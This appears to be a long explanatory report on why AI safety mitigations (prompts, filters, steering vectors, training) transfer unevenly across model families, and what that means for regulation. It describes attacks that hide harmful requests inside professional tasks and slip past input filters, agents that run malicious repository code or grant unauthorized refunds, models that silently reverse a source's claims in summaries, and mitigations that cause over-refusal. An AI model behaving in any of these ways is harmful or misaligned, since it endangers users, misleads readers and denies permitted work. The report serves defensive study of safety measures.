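# Why safety mitigations fail to transfer between AI model families, and what that means for mandated controls

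## What a mitigation changes, and what it means for it to transfer

A safety mitigation is any measure meant to lower the rate of a harmful behaviour in an AI model or in the product built on it. In a large language model, a program that generates text, the harmful behaviour might be giving a recipe for a nerve agent or leaking a customer's records. The mitigation might be a paragraph of instructions, a second program that screens the answers, or further training. A mitigation transfers if it also works on models other than the one its designers tested it on. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) note in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* that designers validate most defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) on a single model. Transfer matters to lawmakers because a legal requirement usually covers many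 models.

### How a language model is made

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly, including text that nobody would want from a product. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce examples of good responses. Preference optimisation trains it on comparisons in which people or another model have marked the better of two answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the target of SFT as a curated answer and the target of preference optimisation as a ranking of candidate behaviours.

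Developers have two common ways of using such rankings to update a model's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then have the language model generate answers and reinforce those that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that this saves work because the model doesn't generate new answers during training. Reinforcement learning can also use rewards based on a program's checks, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

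Few developers publish every step of training, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a version with 32 billion weights: pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, a shorter stretch on selected material, SFT on about 2.25 million examples, then DPO and reinforcement learning. Safety prompts made up just under 4% of the SFT examples. The model's safety score, where higher is better, was 64.8 after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. The team then continued reinforcement learning on the same data, from 750 steps to 2,300, and the score rose to 83.6 before the computing budget ran out. A finished model's safety can therefore depend on how much training its developer's budget allows.

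### Where families differ

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture and a training lineage, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Families can differ at every stage just described. Olmo 3 is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model pretrained on 33 trillion tokens that has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. The post-training also differs. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate all the experts.

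Some differences between models affect the places where a mitigation would have to act. In a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer reads from and adds to one running vector, the residual stream. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that widens this stream to four branches and makes three of every four layers recurrent, so that they carry a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at each token. An instruction to "add this vector to the residual stream at layer 16" is incomplete for such a model. The word "family" can also be loose, since earlier Qwen models lacked the wider stream and still older ones also lacked the recurrent layers.

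Models also differ in prompt format, which can affect how a control is applied. Many chat models have a separate slot, the system prompt, for the operator's standing instructions. According to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, Gemma models up to version 3 have no such slot, so the operator has to put the instructions in the user's first message. Gemma 4 adds a system turn and new control markers, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*. An operator could therefore follow a rule requiring a warning "in the system prompt" exactly on Gemma 4 but only approximately on Gemma 3.

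However, model families can share data and components. Ettinger and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 to generate the responses for their safety examples, and Olmo's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, derives from one of OpenAI's. This sharing gives some reason to expect mitigations to transfer.

### What a mitigation touches

Some mitigations act on a model's inputs or outputs and leave the model itself unchanged. A safety instruction is text added to the prompt that tells the model to avoid a harmful behaviour. A filter is a separate program or model that checks or rewrites inputs or outputs. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can use either. The same safety instruction can be added to nearly any model's prompt, but its effect depends on how post-training taught that model to treat instructions.

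Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers passed between layers while the model runs. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to add a vector associated with some behaviour to the residual stream. This disturbs the patterns that pretraining established and can harm fluency and general ability. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, and a vector from one model cannot be added to another whose residual stream has a different width.

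Safety training changes a model's weights through any of the post-training methods above. A developer can reuse the training data on another base model, but that model starts from different weights, so the result may differ.

### Measuring the effect

To say how well a mitigation works on a model, one needs a failure rate. For deliberate attacks the usual one is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that yield the harmful behaviour. A judge, which may be a person, a list of key phrases or another language model, labels each response as harmful or acceptable. The effect of a mitigation on model *m* is then

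e(m) = failure rate of *m* without the mitigation − failure rate of *m* with it,

in percentage points. Helm and colleagues use the same difference, and so does *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), where a negative number marks a defence that made matters worse. Suppose a developer tries one safety instruction on five invented models, and also counts how many harmless requests each refuses:

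| Model | Failures without | Failures with | e(m) | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 30 | 4%, 5% |
| B | 40% | 32% | 8 | 4%, 5% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 0 | 4%, 5% |
| D | 25% | 31% | −6 | 4%, 5% |
| E | 40% | 10% | 30 | 4%, 35% |

A model with a large e(m) can still be unsafe. Model C fails least often even though it gains nothing from the mitigation. It had almost no headroom, which is how far a model's unmitigated failure rate could fall. Real models also have very different starting points. Ettinger and colleagues report safety scores of 30.3 and 88.5 for two of the models they compared with Olmo.

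The two rates subtracted in e(m) must be measured with the same requests, the same number of attempts and the same judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons of attack success rates to a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The choice of judge can affect the measured rate a good deal. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o classified 12.1% of a sample of 190 responses as compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 classified 4.7% of the same sample that way.

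Comparing e(m) *between* models also requires a judge that is about equally accurate on each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt that judges meet this requirement. It compared four judge models with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy varied with the attack and the model under test, often falling close to chance. The human labellers saw only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample is mostly hard cases, and accuracy on it is weak evidence of accuracy over all responses.

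### Four ways to fail

The effect may shrink, as it does on model B. *SafeRedirect* (2026) reports that one system-level instruction left GPT-5.2 with an unsafe rate of 0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 17.0% and MiniMax M2.7 with 26.7%. These are the rates that remained, not e(m). GLM-5 also ended near zero, at 0.3%, but it was less vulnerable to begin with, so the instruction could lower its rate by less.

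The mitigation's effect, e(m), may be zero. That is harmless on model C, where there was little to fix, but it matters on a model that fails 40% of the time. Readers can't distinguish these two cases from a table that lists only e(m).

The effect may change sign, as on model D. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a real example from safety training. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, here to pass on safe behaviour. When distillation used the chat template, the markers that separate user from assistant, the resulting models had a higher attack success rate than the base models they started from. This harmful effect transferred across all three families tested.

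Finally, the effect may survive at a new cost, as on model E. The commonest cost is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two things that can lie behind a higher refusal rate, using a method from the psychology of perception. Let H be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and FA the share of safe ones it refuses, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

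d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

The first quantity, d′, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, c, measures reluctance to refuse. Across 13 models, replacing a vague safety instruction with an explicit one that included a default for doubtful cases lowered average c from 0.506 to 0.363, while average d′ rose only slightly, from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with these average values would refuse 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%. Many operators would accept that trade, but it comes mostly from a greater readiness to refuse, with little improvement in telling the requests apart.

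The same experiment contains good evidence of transfer. Instructions that stressed refusing made all 13 models more inclined to refuse than instructions that stressed answering did. Three were proprietary models tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence for a consistent effect comes mainly from the open models.

A mitigation can also make models refuse many more harmless requests. When Helm and colleagues defended models by placing one example of an attack and a refusal before each prompt, compliance with harmless requests fell from 73% to 41%. On new attacks, attack success fell by about as much as over-refusal rose. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests on 21 models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). A regulator therefore can't infer one rate from the other, so a test of a mitigation has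 to measure both.

### Direct and refitted transfer

The claim that a mitigation "works on other models" can refer to direct transfer or refitted transfer. Direct transfer means using the same prompt, vector or filter unchanged on a new model. Refitted transfer means repeating the procedure that produced the mitigation, with fresh tuning on the new model.

Helm and colleagues tested direct transfer by picking the most effective of 220 candidate examples for each of 23 models, then using it unchanged on other models. Examples borrowed from a model of the same provider cut attack success by an average of 28.6 points as measured by one judge and 21.2 by another. On the first judge's scores, they did no better than examples borrowed from a randomly chosen model or drawn at random from the pool. Examples borrowed from the model with the most similar responses did somewhat better, cutting attack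 success by 32.7 and 22.1 points.

Refitting matters most where a mitigation depends on a model's internals. *AnchorRep* (2026) presents a defence built around the representations at one chosen layer. On one 32-layer model, moving the defence from layer 15 to layer 16 cut attack success rates on three tests from 21, 22 and 13% to 1, 0 and 2%. On a larger Qwen model, the rates stayed between 0 and 3% over a wide band of layers. A layer setting copied from the Qwen model could therefore easily have been wrong for the 32-layer model.

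Some cases fall between transfer and refitting. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from small Llama 3 models to a larger one by fitting a map between their embedding spaces. In most cases the translated vector had a similar effect to the original. This avoided deriving the vector again, but it required fitting the map with access to both models' weights, so for legal purposes it is closer to refitting.

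A regulator needs to know whether a claim is about direct or refitted transfer, because the two support different requirements. Evidence of direct transfer supports requiring companies to install a specific mitigation. Evidence of refitted transfer supports only the claim that a competent team, with access to the model and a way to measure failures, can probably get the effect by redoing the work. A company that rents a model over the internet may be able to add a prompt but not refit a steering vector. A developer who copies the published settings without retuning them may formally comply while using a mitigation that does nothing.

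### What a technique rule assumes

A technique rule names the measure to use, rather than the result to reach or the process to follow. It assumes that e(m) is positive and large enough for every model it covers, which an average cannot establish. The average e(m) over the five invented models is 12.4 points, but requiring the instruction for all of them would make model D more dangerous, burden model C for no gain, and leave model E refusing a third of its users' harmless requests.

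The set of models covered also changes, because a rule written for today's families will apply to their successors. Successors can differ from the models tested: Gemma's prompt format and Qwen's internal layout have both changed between versions. Tests on existing models measure e(m) for only a sample of the models covered, and the rule extends the result to models that nobody has built yet.

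## Safety instructions and filters placed around the model

An operator can paste a safety instruction into almost any model's prompt, but the model processes it as text along with the user's request and generates a continuation of the whole. No other part of the system makes that continuation comply with the instruction. In post-training, developers reward models both for obeying instructions, often giving priority to those in the system prompt, and for finishing users' tasks. When an instruction and a task conflict, the result depends on how strongly the developer rewarded each, which outsiders rarely know.

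### Tasks that call for harmful content

*SafeRedirect* concerns a conflict of this kind. A user sets an ordinary professional job, such as testing a content filter, that the model can complete only by writing harmful material. The user never asks for the material outright, and the model works out for itself that the job needs it. The paper pictures the model as choosing the response *y* that maximises

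α · H(y) + (1 − α) · S(y),

where H measures how well the response completes the task, S measures how safe it is, and α is the weight that the model gives to completing tasks. This is only a picture, since the experiments did not measure α, but it makes a prediction. A general reminder to be safe leaves the model with the same two options, to finish the job harmfully or to fail at it, so the reminder should do little where α is high. An instruction that supplies a harmless way to finish should do more, because the model then gives up less of H by being safe.

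The experiment put 300 requests to each of seven models under three conditions. In the first, the model had no safety instruction. In the second, it had a generic instruction to check whether the request was harmful and to refuse if so. In the third, it had a specific instruction that described the situation and directed it to let the task fail on purpose, output a given one-word refusal, and leave the blanks in the data unfilled. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses.

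| Model | No instruction | Generic | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58.7 | 25.7 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | 50.0 | 20.7 | 0.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.3 | 76.0 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 90.7 | 91.3 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.7 | 54.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0 | 57.7 | 17.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 69.3 | 59.3 | 26.7 |

The generic instruction lowered the rate of unsafe responses by 33 points on GPT-5.2 but had no effect on Grok 4.1 Fast, which had the most room to improve of the seven models. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because α can be chosen for each model to match its result. The specific instruction lowered the rate on every model, by between 43 and 87 points. This is good evidence of direct transfer, because the same text helped on models from seven developers. The remaining rates still varied widely, and five of the seven models would have met a requirement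 of fewer than 5% unsafe responses.

These numbers make the instruction look better than it is. The judge, Grok 4.1, scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as unsafe, so the numbers leave out milder harm. The experiments also tested the instruction only against attacks, so they don't show whether it makes models refuse legitimate work on content filters.

Which parts of the specific instruction mattered depended on the model. The researchers removed one component at a time on three of the models. Without the one-word refusal, the unsafe rate on Grok rose from 4% to 82%, close to the rate with no defence, while Kimi's stayed at about 3%. Without the order to leave the blanks unfilled, Kimi's rate rose from 3% to 23%, while Grok's went from 4% to 3%. MiniMax needed both components. Someone who tested shortened versions only on Kimi would have had good reason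 to cut the refusal, which would have made the instruction nearly useless on Grok.

Permission to fail the task and the description of the situation each helped on all three models. When the researchers replaced the description with a general reference to tasks that require harmful content, the unsafe rate rose to 15% on Kimi, 50% on MiniMax and 90% on Grok. Both this weaker version and the full one would satisfy a rule that required "an instruction not to produce harmful content".

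The specific instruction has a narrower advantage than the table suggests. An attack that hides requests inside program code succeeded on Grok 48% of the time. The specific instruction lowered that rate to 21% and the generic one lowered it to 17%, although the generic one had no effect on Grok against the first attack. The effect e(m) therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, so a result for one attack is weak evidence of the effect on another.

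### Models that quietly change what a source says

Safety instructions can also target failures that safety training helped to cause. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies models that misreport a document because its claim conflicts with what they learned in training. A model asked to summarize a study which concludes that vaccines permanently alter human DNA may write that the study found they do not. Someone who needs to know what the study claims, perhaps to rebut it, gets no sign that the summary has reversed the claim.

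The team wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, about 264 words long and written like an institution's research summary, and only the central claim differs. In one it is a claim that models accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and in the other it is a conflicting claim. The model had to summarise each document in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The main measure is a gap:

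gap = faithful summaries of agreeable documents (%) − faithful summaries of disagreeable documents (%).

A model that is bad at summarising would do badly on both kinds of document, so the gap isolates the effect of the disagreement. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, judged the summaries. On a sample of 100, its verdicts on faithfulness always matched the majority of five human raters.

All 22 models and training checkpoints had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. On contested political, moral and scientific questions, where a model has no firm belief to defend, the gap was close to zero. Four of the training pipelines had public checkpoints, so the team could follow the gap through post-training:

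| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The largest increase came with DPO in all four pipelines. Reinforcement learning then narrowed the gap slightly in two of them and barely changed it in the other two. DPO also made the failures harder to notice. On safety-related topics, the larger Tulu model reversed the document's claim without comment in 6% of summaries before DPO and 47% after, while the share that hedged the claim rose from 2% to 5%.

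Safety data accounts for only part of this gap. Zahraei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice with the Tulu recipe, once with all the data and once without the safety examples. Leaving those examples out made the model 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics after DPO, but the overall gap only fell from 21.8 to 20.2 points. It also lowered the model's average score on safety tests from 80 to 48. Few developers would accept that drop, which makes it attractive to try fixing the problem with instructions instead.

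Zahraei and colleagues instructed models to report only what the document states, and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own. Across fifteen models and checkpoints, the share of disagreeable documents summarised faithfully rose by a median of 8.8 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 78.6% to 96.1% and Llama 3.1 70B from 69.6% to 86.8%. Zahraei and colleagues count five models that the instruction made worse, but one of these did not change and another lost 0.3 points, or about three documents in 940. The other three lost 2.1, 5.2 and 6.6 points.

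All three are the smaller models in families whose larger model gained. The next table shows the change in percentage points for the finished models in the four families that the team tested at two sizes.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | −2.1 | +17.2 |
| Tulu 3 (8B, 70B) | −5.2 | +13.3 |
| Olmo 3 (7B, 32B) | +6.7 | +13.0 |
| Gemma 3 (12B, 27B) | −6.6 | +8.5 |

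Differences in starting faithfulness explain some of this. The small Llama model was already faithful 90% of the time, so it had little room to improve. But the Gemma models started at similar levels, 86.7% and 85.0%, and then moved in opposite directions. A certificate covering the whole Gemma 3 family would be wrong about one of the two. The family may be too broad a unit for certifying an instruction, even without considering transfer between families.

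The smaller Gemma model also shows how a sensible instruction can do harm. Without the instruction, its summaries of documents that assert social stereotypes were faithful 87% of the time, and many of them reported the claim and then added a separate note of disagreement. These notes were an acceptable way to handle the conflict, but the instruction banned all added judgement. The notes disappeared, and faithfulness on those documents fell to 61%. Predicting this would have required knowing the model's habits as well as the instruction's text.

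Even where the instruction helped, it rarely solved the problem. Only five of the fifteen models were faithful more than 93% of the time afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 66.7% to 75.5%, compared with 99% on documents it agreed with. Asking a model to reason step by step before summarising also had mixed effects. The gap widened from 26 to 41 points on Llama 3.1 70B but narrowed from 31 to 27 on Tulu 3 70B, which the Allen Institute trained from the same base model. Retraining helped more, reducing the gap on a Tulu model from 21.6 to 10.7 points when the team reran DPO with faithful summaries as the preferred answers.

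### Reminders to agents

Agents are models that act through tools over several steps, and their operators often rely on written rules to limit what they do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that tested safety prompts on agents.

In the first, each agent had a memory of past interactions and the feedback they had earned. Such a memory can teach an agent bad habits, such as offering unauthorized refunds because customers rate them highly. The researchers wrote 40 cases covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each response was safe. They ran the cases without the memory, with it, and with both the memory and a safety prompt. The arrows in their results show the change from memory alone to memory with the safety prompt.

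The prompt had its largest effect on GPT-5.2 in sales, where the model was unsafe in 40% of cases without the memory, 100% with it, and 0% once the researchers added the prompt. In customer service, GPT-5.2 stayed at 100% with the same prompt. Kimi K2's unsafe rate in sales rose from 80% to 100% with the prompt, and the rate for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B also rose.

Those rises are weak evidence of harm. Every rate in the experiment is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten cases per field. A rise of 20 points would then be only two cases and could easily be chance, while a fall from ten unsafe cases to none is unlikely to be. Averages across the four fields are steadier, and they still differ a lot between models. The prompt lowered the unsafe rate by 40 points on Gemini 3 Pro and by 30 on GPT-5.2, made no difference on Kimi K2, and raised it by 5 on Seed-OSS. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was never unsafe,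 even without the prompt, so the prompt could not lower its rate.

The second experiment is more informative. In 371 cases, an agent searching for software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found a repository containing malicious code. In another 25, the agent had built a tool for one task and might reuse it unsafely on a more sensitive one. The table shows the percentage of unsafe outcomes before and after the researchers added the safety reminder to treat downloaded code and the agents' own earlier tools as potentially unsafe.

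| Model | Malicious code, before | After | Tool reuse, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 2.7 | 56 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 3.1 | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.7 | 20.8 | 24 | 20 |
| GLM-4.7 | 93.3 | 60.3 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3-max | 94.1 | 64.5 | 44 | 36 |
| Grok 4 | 94.4 | 70.0 | 48 | 32 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 82.1 | 65.5 | 52 | 48 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 32 | 32 |
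| Kimi K2 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 40 | 52 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89.0 | 89.2 | 52 | 44 |

Before the reminder, all ten models failed between 82% and 95% of the malicious-code cases, so they had nearly the same room to improve, and with 371 cases the sampling error is only a few points. The reminder almost eliminated the failures on two models but had no measurable effect on Kimi K2 or Seed-OSS. The average improvement of 35 points therefore poorly predicts the result for most of the models. The tool-reuse results are less precise, because a single case changes the rate by 4 points, but the same reminder that cut Claude's failures on downloaded code by 83 points did not change its reuse of unsafe tools.

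All 371 repositories were malicious, so the successes may have come from agents that responded to the reminder by rejecting every outside repository. Such an agent would score perfectly but be of little use to a programmer. Liu and colleagues would have needed to test a matching set of clean repositories to rule this out.

### Over-refusal, and other languages

One study did measure both attack success and over-refusal. In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested safety prompts on two vision-language models, which take an image together with a text question. Some requests to such models are dangerous only when the text and image are combined. For example, a harmless-looking question may suggest using a harmless-looking object in a way that could hurt someone. The team wrote one prompt telling the model to assess the text, one for the image, and one for the two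 together. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over four kinds of unsafe request, and the over-refusal rate on safe requests, both in per cent.

| Safety prompt | Qwen3-VL, attacks | Qwen3-VL, over-refusal | Kimi-VL, attacks | Kimi-VL, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 3.0 | 84.0 | 3.0 |
| Assess the text | 27.4 | 6.0 | 77.9 | 1.0 |
| Assess the image | 16.4 | 56.5 | 78.1 | 1.0 |
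| Assess both | 28.4 | 4.5 | 78.6 | 1.0 |

Averaged over the three prompts, attack success on Qwen3-VL fell from 41% to 24% and over-refusal rose from 3% to 22%. This average overstates how much over-refusal prompting has to cause, because nearly all of it came from the image prompt. An operator who chose the text prompt would have lowered attack success by 14 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 3.

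The choice of prompt made little difference on Kimi-VL. Each prompt lowered attack success by about 6 points, and over-refusal fell slightly. The image prompt that made Qwen refuse more than half of all safe requests did not have that effect on Kimi, but it also did little to reduce attacks. The simplest explanation is that all three prompts had little influence on Kimi's responses. Yang and colleagues identified refusals mainly by matching set phrases, so differences in how the models word their refusals could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

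The language of the conversation may matter too. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten AI agents playing characters in a scripted scenario with coercive episodes. Some or all of the agents received a safety instruction, which was in English even when the conversation was not. Fukui scored each group on an index of "collective pathology", which combines counts of sexual and protective terms with the share of output that agents kept as private monologue. In 150 simulations, giving the instruction to more agents lowered the index in English conversations (by 1.84 standard deviations) and raised it in Japanese ones (by 0.77).

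A follow-up with 1,174 simulations in 16 languages found the expected benefit in eight, including English, Russian and Turkish. In the other eight, including Dutch, French, Japanese and Arabic, the index rose or did not fall. This is better evidence that the benefit can disappear in another language than that the instruction does harm there, because the second eight, taken together, showed no significant change as more agents received the instruction. The two groups of languages differed only in private monologue, and not significantly in sexual or protective terms, so the higher scores do not mean that the agents said worse things to each other. A smaller study of three model families found the English benefit in all of them, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model. A language model translated Fukui's word lists, no native speakers reviewed them, and nobody else has yet used the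 index. Still, an operator who has tested an instruction only in English has no good reason to assume that it works in the product's other languages.

### What a filter avoids

A filter doesn't need the main model to obey anything. An input filter reads the request before the model does and gives the same verdict whichever model stands behind it. For this reason filters should carry over between models better than instructions do, and for a filter that only blocks requests the reasoning can be exact. Suppose that a model without the filter fails on a share *p* of the attacks in a test, and that the filter blocks a share *r* of the attacks that would have succeeded. The failure rate falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *r*), so

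e(m) = p · r.

Neither factor can be negative. A blocking filter can therefore never raise a model's failure rate on a fixed set of attacks, as the instruction about faithful summaries did on three models. (A filter that rewrites requests has no such guarantee, because the model then responds to a different text.)

The effect still varies between models, partly because *p* varies and partly because *r* is calculated only over the attacks that succeed on the model in question. In a hypothetical test with 80 crude attacks and 20 subtle ones, a filter catches all the crude attacks and none of the subtle ones. On a model with no safety training, which fails on all 100, the filter cuts the failure rate from 100% to 20%. On a model that already refuses crude attacks, the filter blocks the same 80 requests but the failure rate stays the same. The filter's published catch rate of 80% would be accurate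 in both cases, but the second operator could not use it to estimate the benefit.

An earlier study tried four input-side defences against the attack in *SafeRedirect*: OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Prompt-Guard classifier, GPT-4o as a checker of prompts, and SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to the prompt. All four failed every time, because the request describes a real professional task and contains nothing for them to detect. A generic safety instruction did better, failing 23% to 93% of the time depending on the model. An input filter catches and misses the same prompts whichever model it protects. If a rule made every company install the same one, an attacker who found a way past it could bypass it in every product, and each product would be back to relying on its own model's training.

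An output filter would at least receive the harmful text. Its task is harder, however, because it must distinguish dangerous passages from similar material that a professional may legitimately need. Its accuracy also depends more on the main model than an input filter's does. Models differ in how they lay out answers, how much they hedge and which languages they switch into, so a classifier trained on one model's answers may be less accurate on another's.

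### A filter that reads the model

Some filters use signals from inside the main model, which gives them better information but makes them dependent on that model. Alongside their prompts, Yang and colleagues tested a filter of this kind that detects unsafe requests. Both of their models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks and a router scores them for every token to choose which few to run. The detector uses a weighted sum of the router scores from all layers at the request's last token to estimate the probability that the request is unsafe. If that probability is at least 0.4, the system refuses before the model writes anything.

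The detector's results varied much less between models than those of the prompts. Average attack success fell from 41% to 4% on Qwen3-VL and from 84% to 4% on Kimi-VL. The final rates were almost the same because the detector makes its decision before the model's own willingness to answer can affect the outcome. On two other collections of unsafe requests that the team had not used in training, attack success fell to zero for both models.

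This is refitted transfer. Direct transfer would have been impossible because each detector needs one weight for every router score in its model, plus a constant, which makes 6,145 parameters for Qwen3-VL and 1,729 for Kimi-VL. Yang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each model on thousands of labelled requests. An operator would need the same data and access to the model's router scores, which companies that rent a model over the internet don't normally get. A model without routers would need a different version. Yang and colleagues built one for Qwen3-VL that uses the activations in its last layer, and it worked nearly as well, with an overall error of 5.3%, compared with 4.4% for the detector that uses router scores.

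The detector was also less general than its perfect scores on the two new collections suggest. In one test, the team left one type of unsafe request at a time out of the training data and measured how often the detector for Qwen3-VL missed that type. For requests that pair a harmless question with an unsafe image, attack success rose from 14.5% to 83.4%, about the same as with no detector. For requests in which text and image are harmless separately but unsafe together, it rose from 2% to 32%. Leaving out either of the other two types made little difference. So the detector catches some kinds of harm only if it was trained on examples of them, and an operator can't tell in advance which kinds those are.

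The detector's side effects also differed between models. At the same threshold of 0.4, over-refusal was 5.5% on Qwen3-VL and 12% on Kimi-VL. Accuracy on an exam-style test of general ability fell from 43% to 41.5% on Qwen3-VL and from 43% to 37% on Kimi-VL. The detector doesn't change the model, so any real loss must come from exam questions it wrongly blocked, though some of the drop could be random variation between runs. Raising the threshold would let through more of these harmless questions, but also more attacks. An operator who refits the detector for a new model therefore has to choose the threshold again too, using harmless requests like those its own users send.

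## Steering a model's internal activations

The detector built on router scores only reads a model's internal signals, whereas steering changes them. For some behaviours, the model's activations when it shows the behaviour differ from its activations when it doesn't by roughly the same vector each time. Steering relies on this consistent difference, which is called the behaviour's direction.

### Making a steering vector

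In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used the most common steering method, contrastive activation addition. It starts with contrasting prompts, each made up of a question *x* and two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour (*y*⁺) and one that doesn't (*y*⁻). The answers are labelled A and B, and the team randomised which answer got which label so that the vector would not simply encode a letter.

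The next step is to run the model on each question twice, once with each answer appended, and record the residual stream at some layer *L* at the position of the answer. The steering vector is the average difference over the whole dataset *D*:

v = (1/|D|) · Σ [a_L(x, y⁺) − a_L(x, y⁻)].

The subtraction removes most of what the two versions share, such as the topic of the question. Averaging across pairs then weakens whatever is specific to any one pair.

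The operator also has to choose a layer and a strength. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on a separate set of questions and settled on layer 13 for Llama 2 7B and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B. The strength is a multiplier, λ. During use, the program replaces the activation *h* at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + λv.

A positive λ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. A common alternative is to remove the direction altogether:

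h′ = h − (h · u)u,

where *u* is *v* scaled to length 1. This needs no strength setting. Methods also differ in which tokens they modify and in whether they act at one layer or many, so a rule that required "activation steering" would leave most of the design open.

### Why copying the vector fails

A difference in width is the simplest obstacle to copying a steering vector from one model to another. The copied vector would fail even between models of equal width, because training gives each axis of the residual stream a different meaning in every model.

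Suppose a model's residual stream is rotated, so that a rotation R is applied to everything the layers write into the stream and every layer undoes R before it reads. (The normalisation steps in real transformers complicate this slightly.) The rotated model gives the same answer as the original to every prompt, but its direction for the behaviour has changed from *v* to R*v*. Adding *v* would now push its activations in an unrelated direction. Two separately trained models differ by much more than a rotation, and layer 13 needn't have the same function in both.

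Direct transfer is more plausible between models that started from the same weights. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language* (Syed, 2026) cites earlier work in which a direction from one fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model also reduced bad behaviour in versions that were fine-tuned differently. For a new family, a developer must either repeat the whole procedure or learn a map from the original model's activation space to the new model's.

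### Some behaviours are easier to steer than others

The best early evidence that repeating the procedure works comes from Tan and colleagues. They built vectors for 40 datasets, each covering one trait or behaviour, in both Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each dataset, they measured the model's preference for the behaviour at seven values of λ, taking the raw score of the answer that showed it minus the raw score of the answer that didn't. They called the slope of this preference against λ the behaviour's steerability.

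The two models differ in size, architecture and training data, but the same behaviours tended to be steerable in both. The rank correlation between the models' steerability was 0.77, and 0.59 when the test prompts included instructions that were absent from the prompts used to train the vectors. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. A developer who fails to steer a behaviour in one model therefore has reason to expect difficulty steering it in another, although a correlation between two models doesn't show how large the effect will be in a third.

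The averages also hide many failures within each model. For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. This was partly because some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, even though the labels were randomised.

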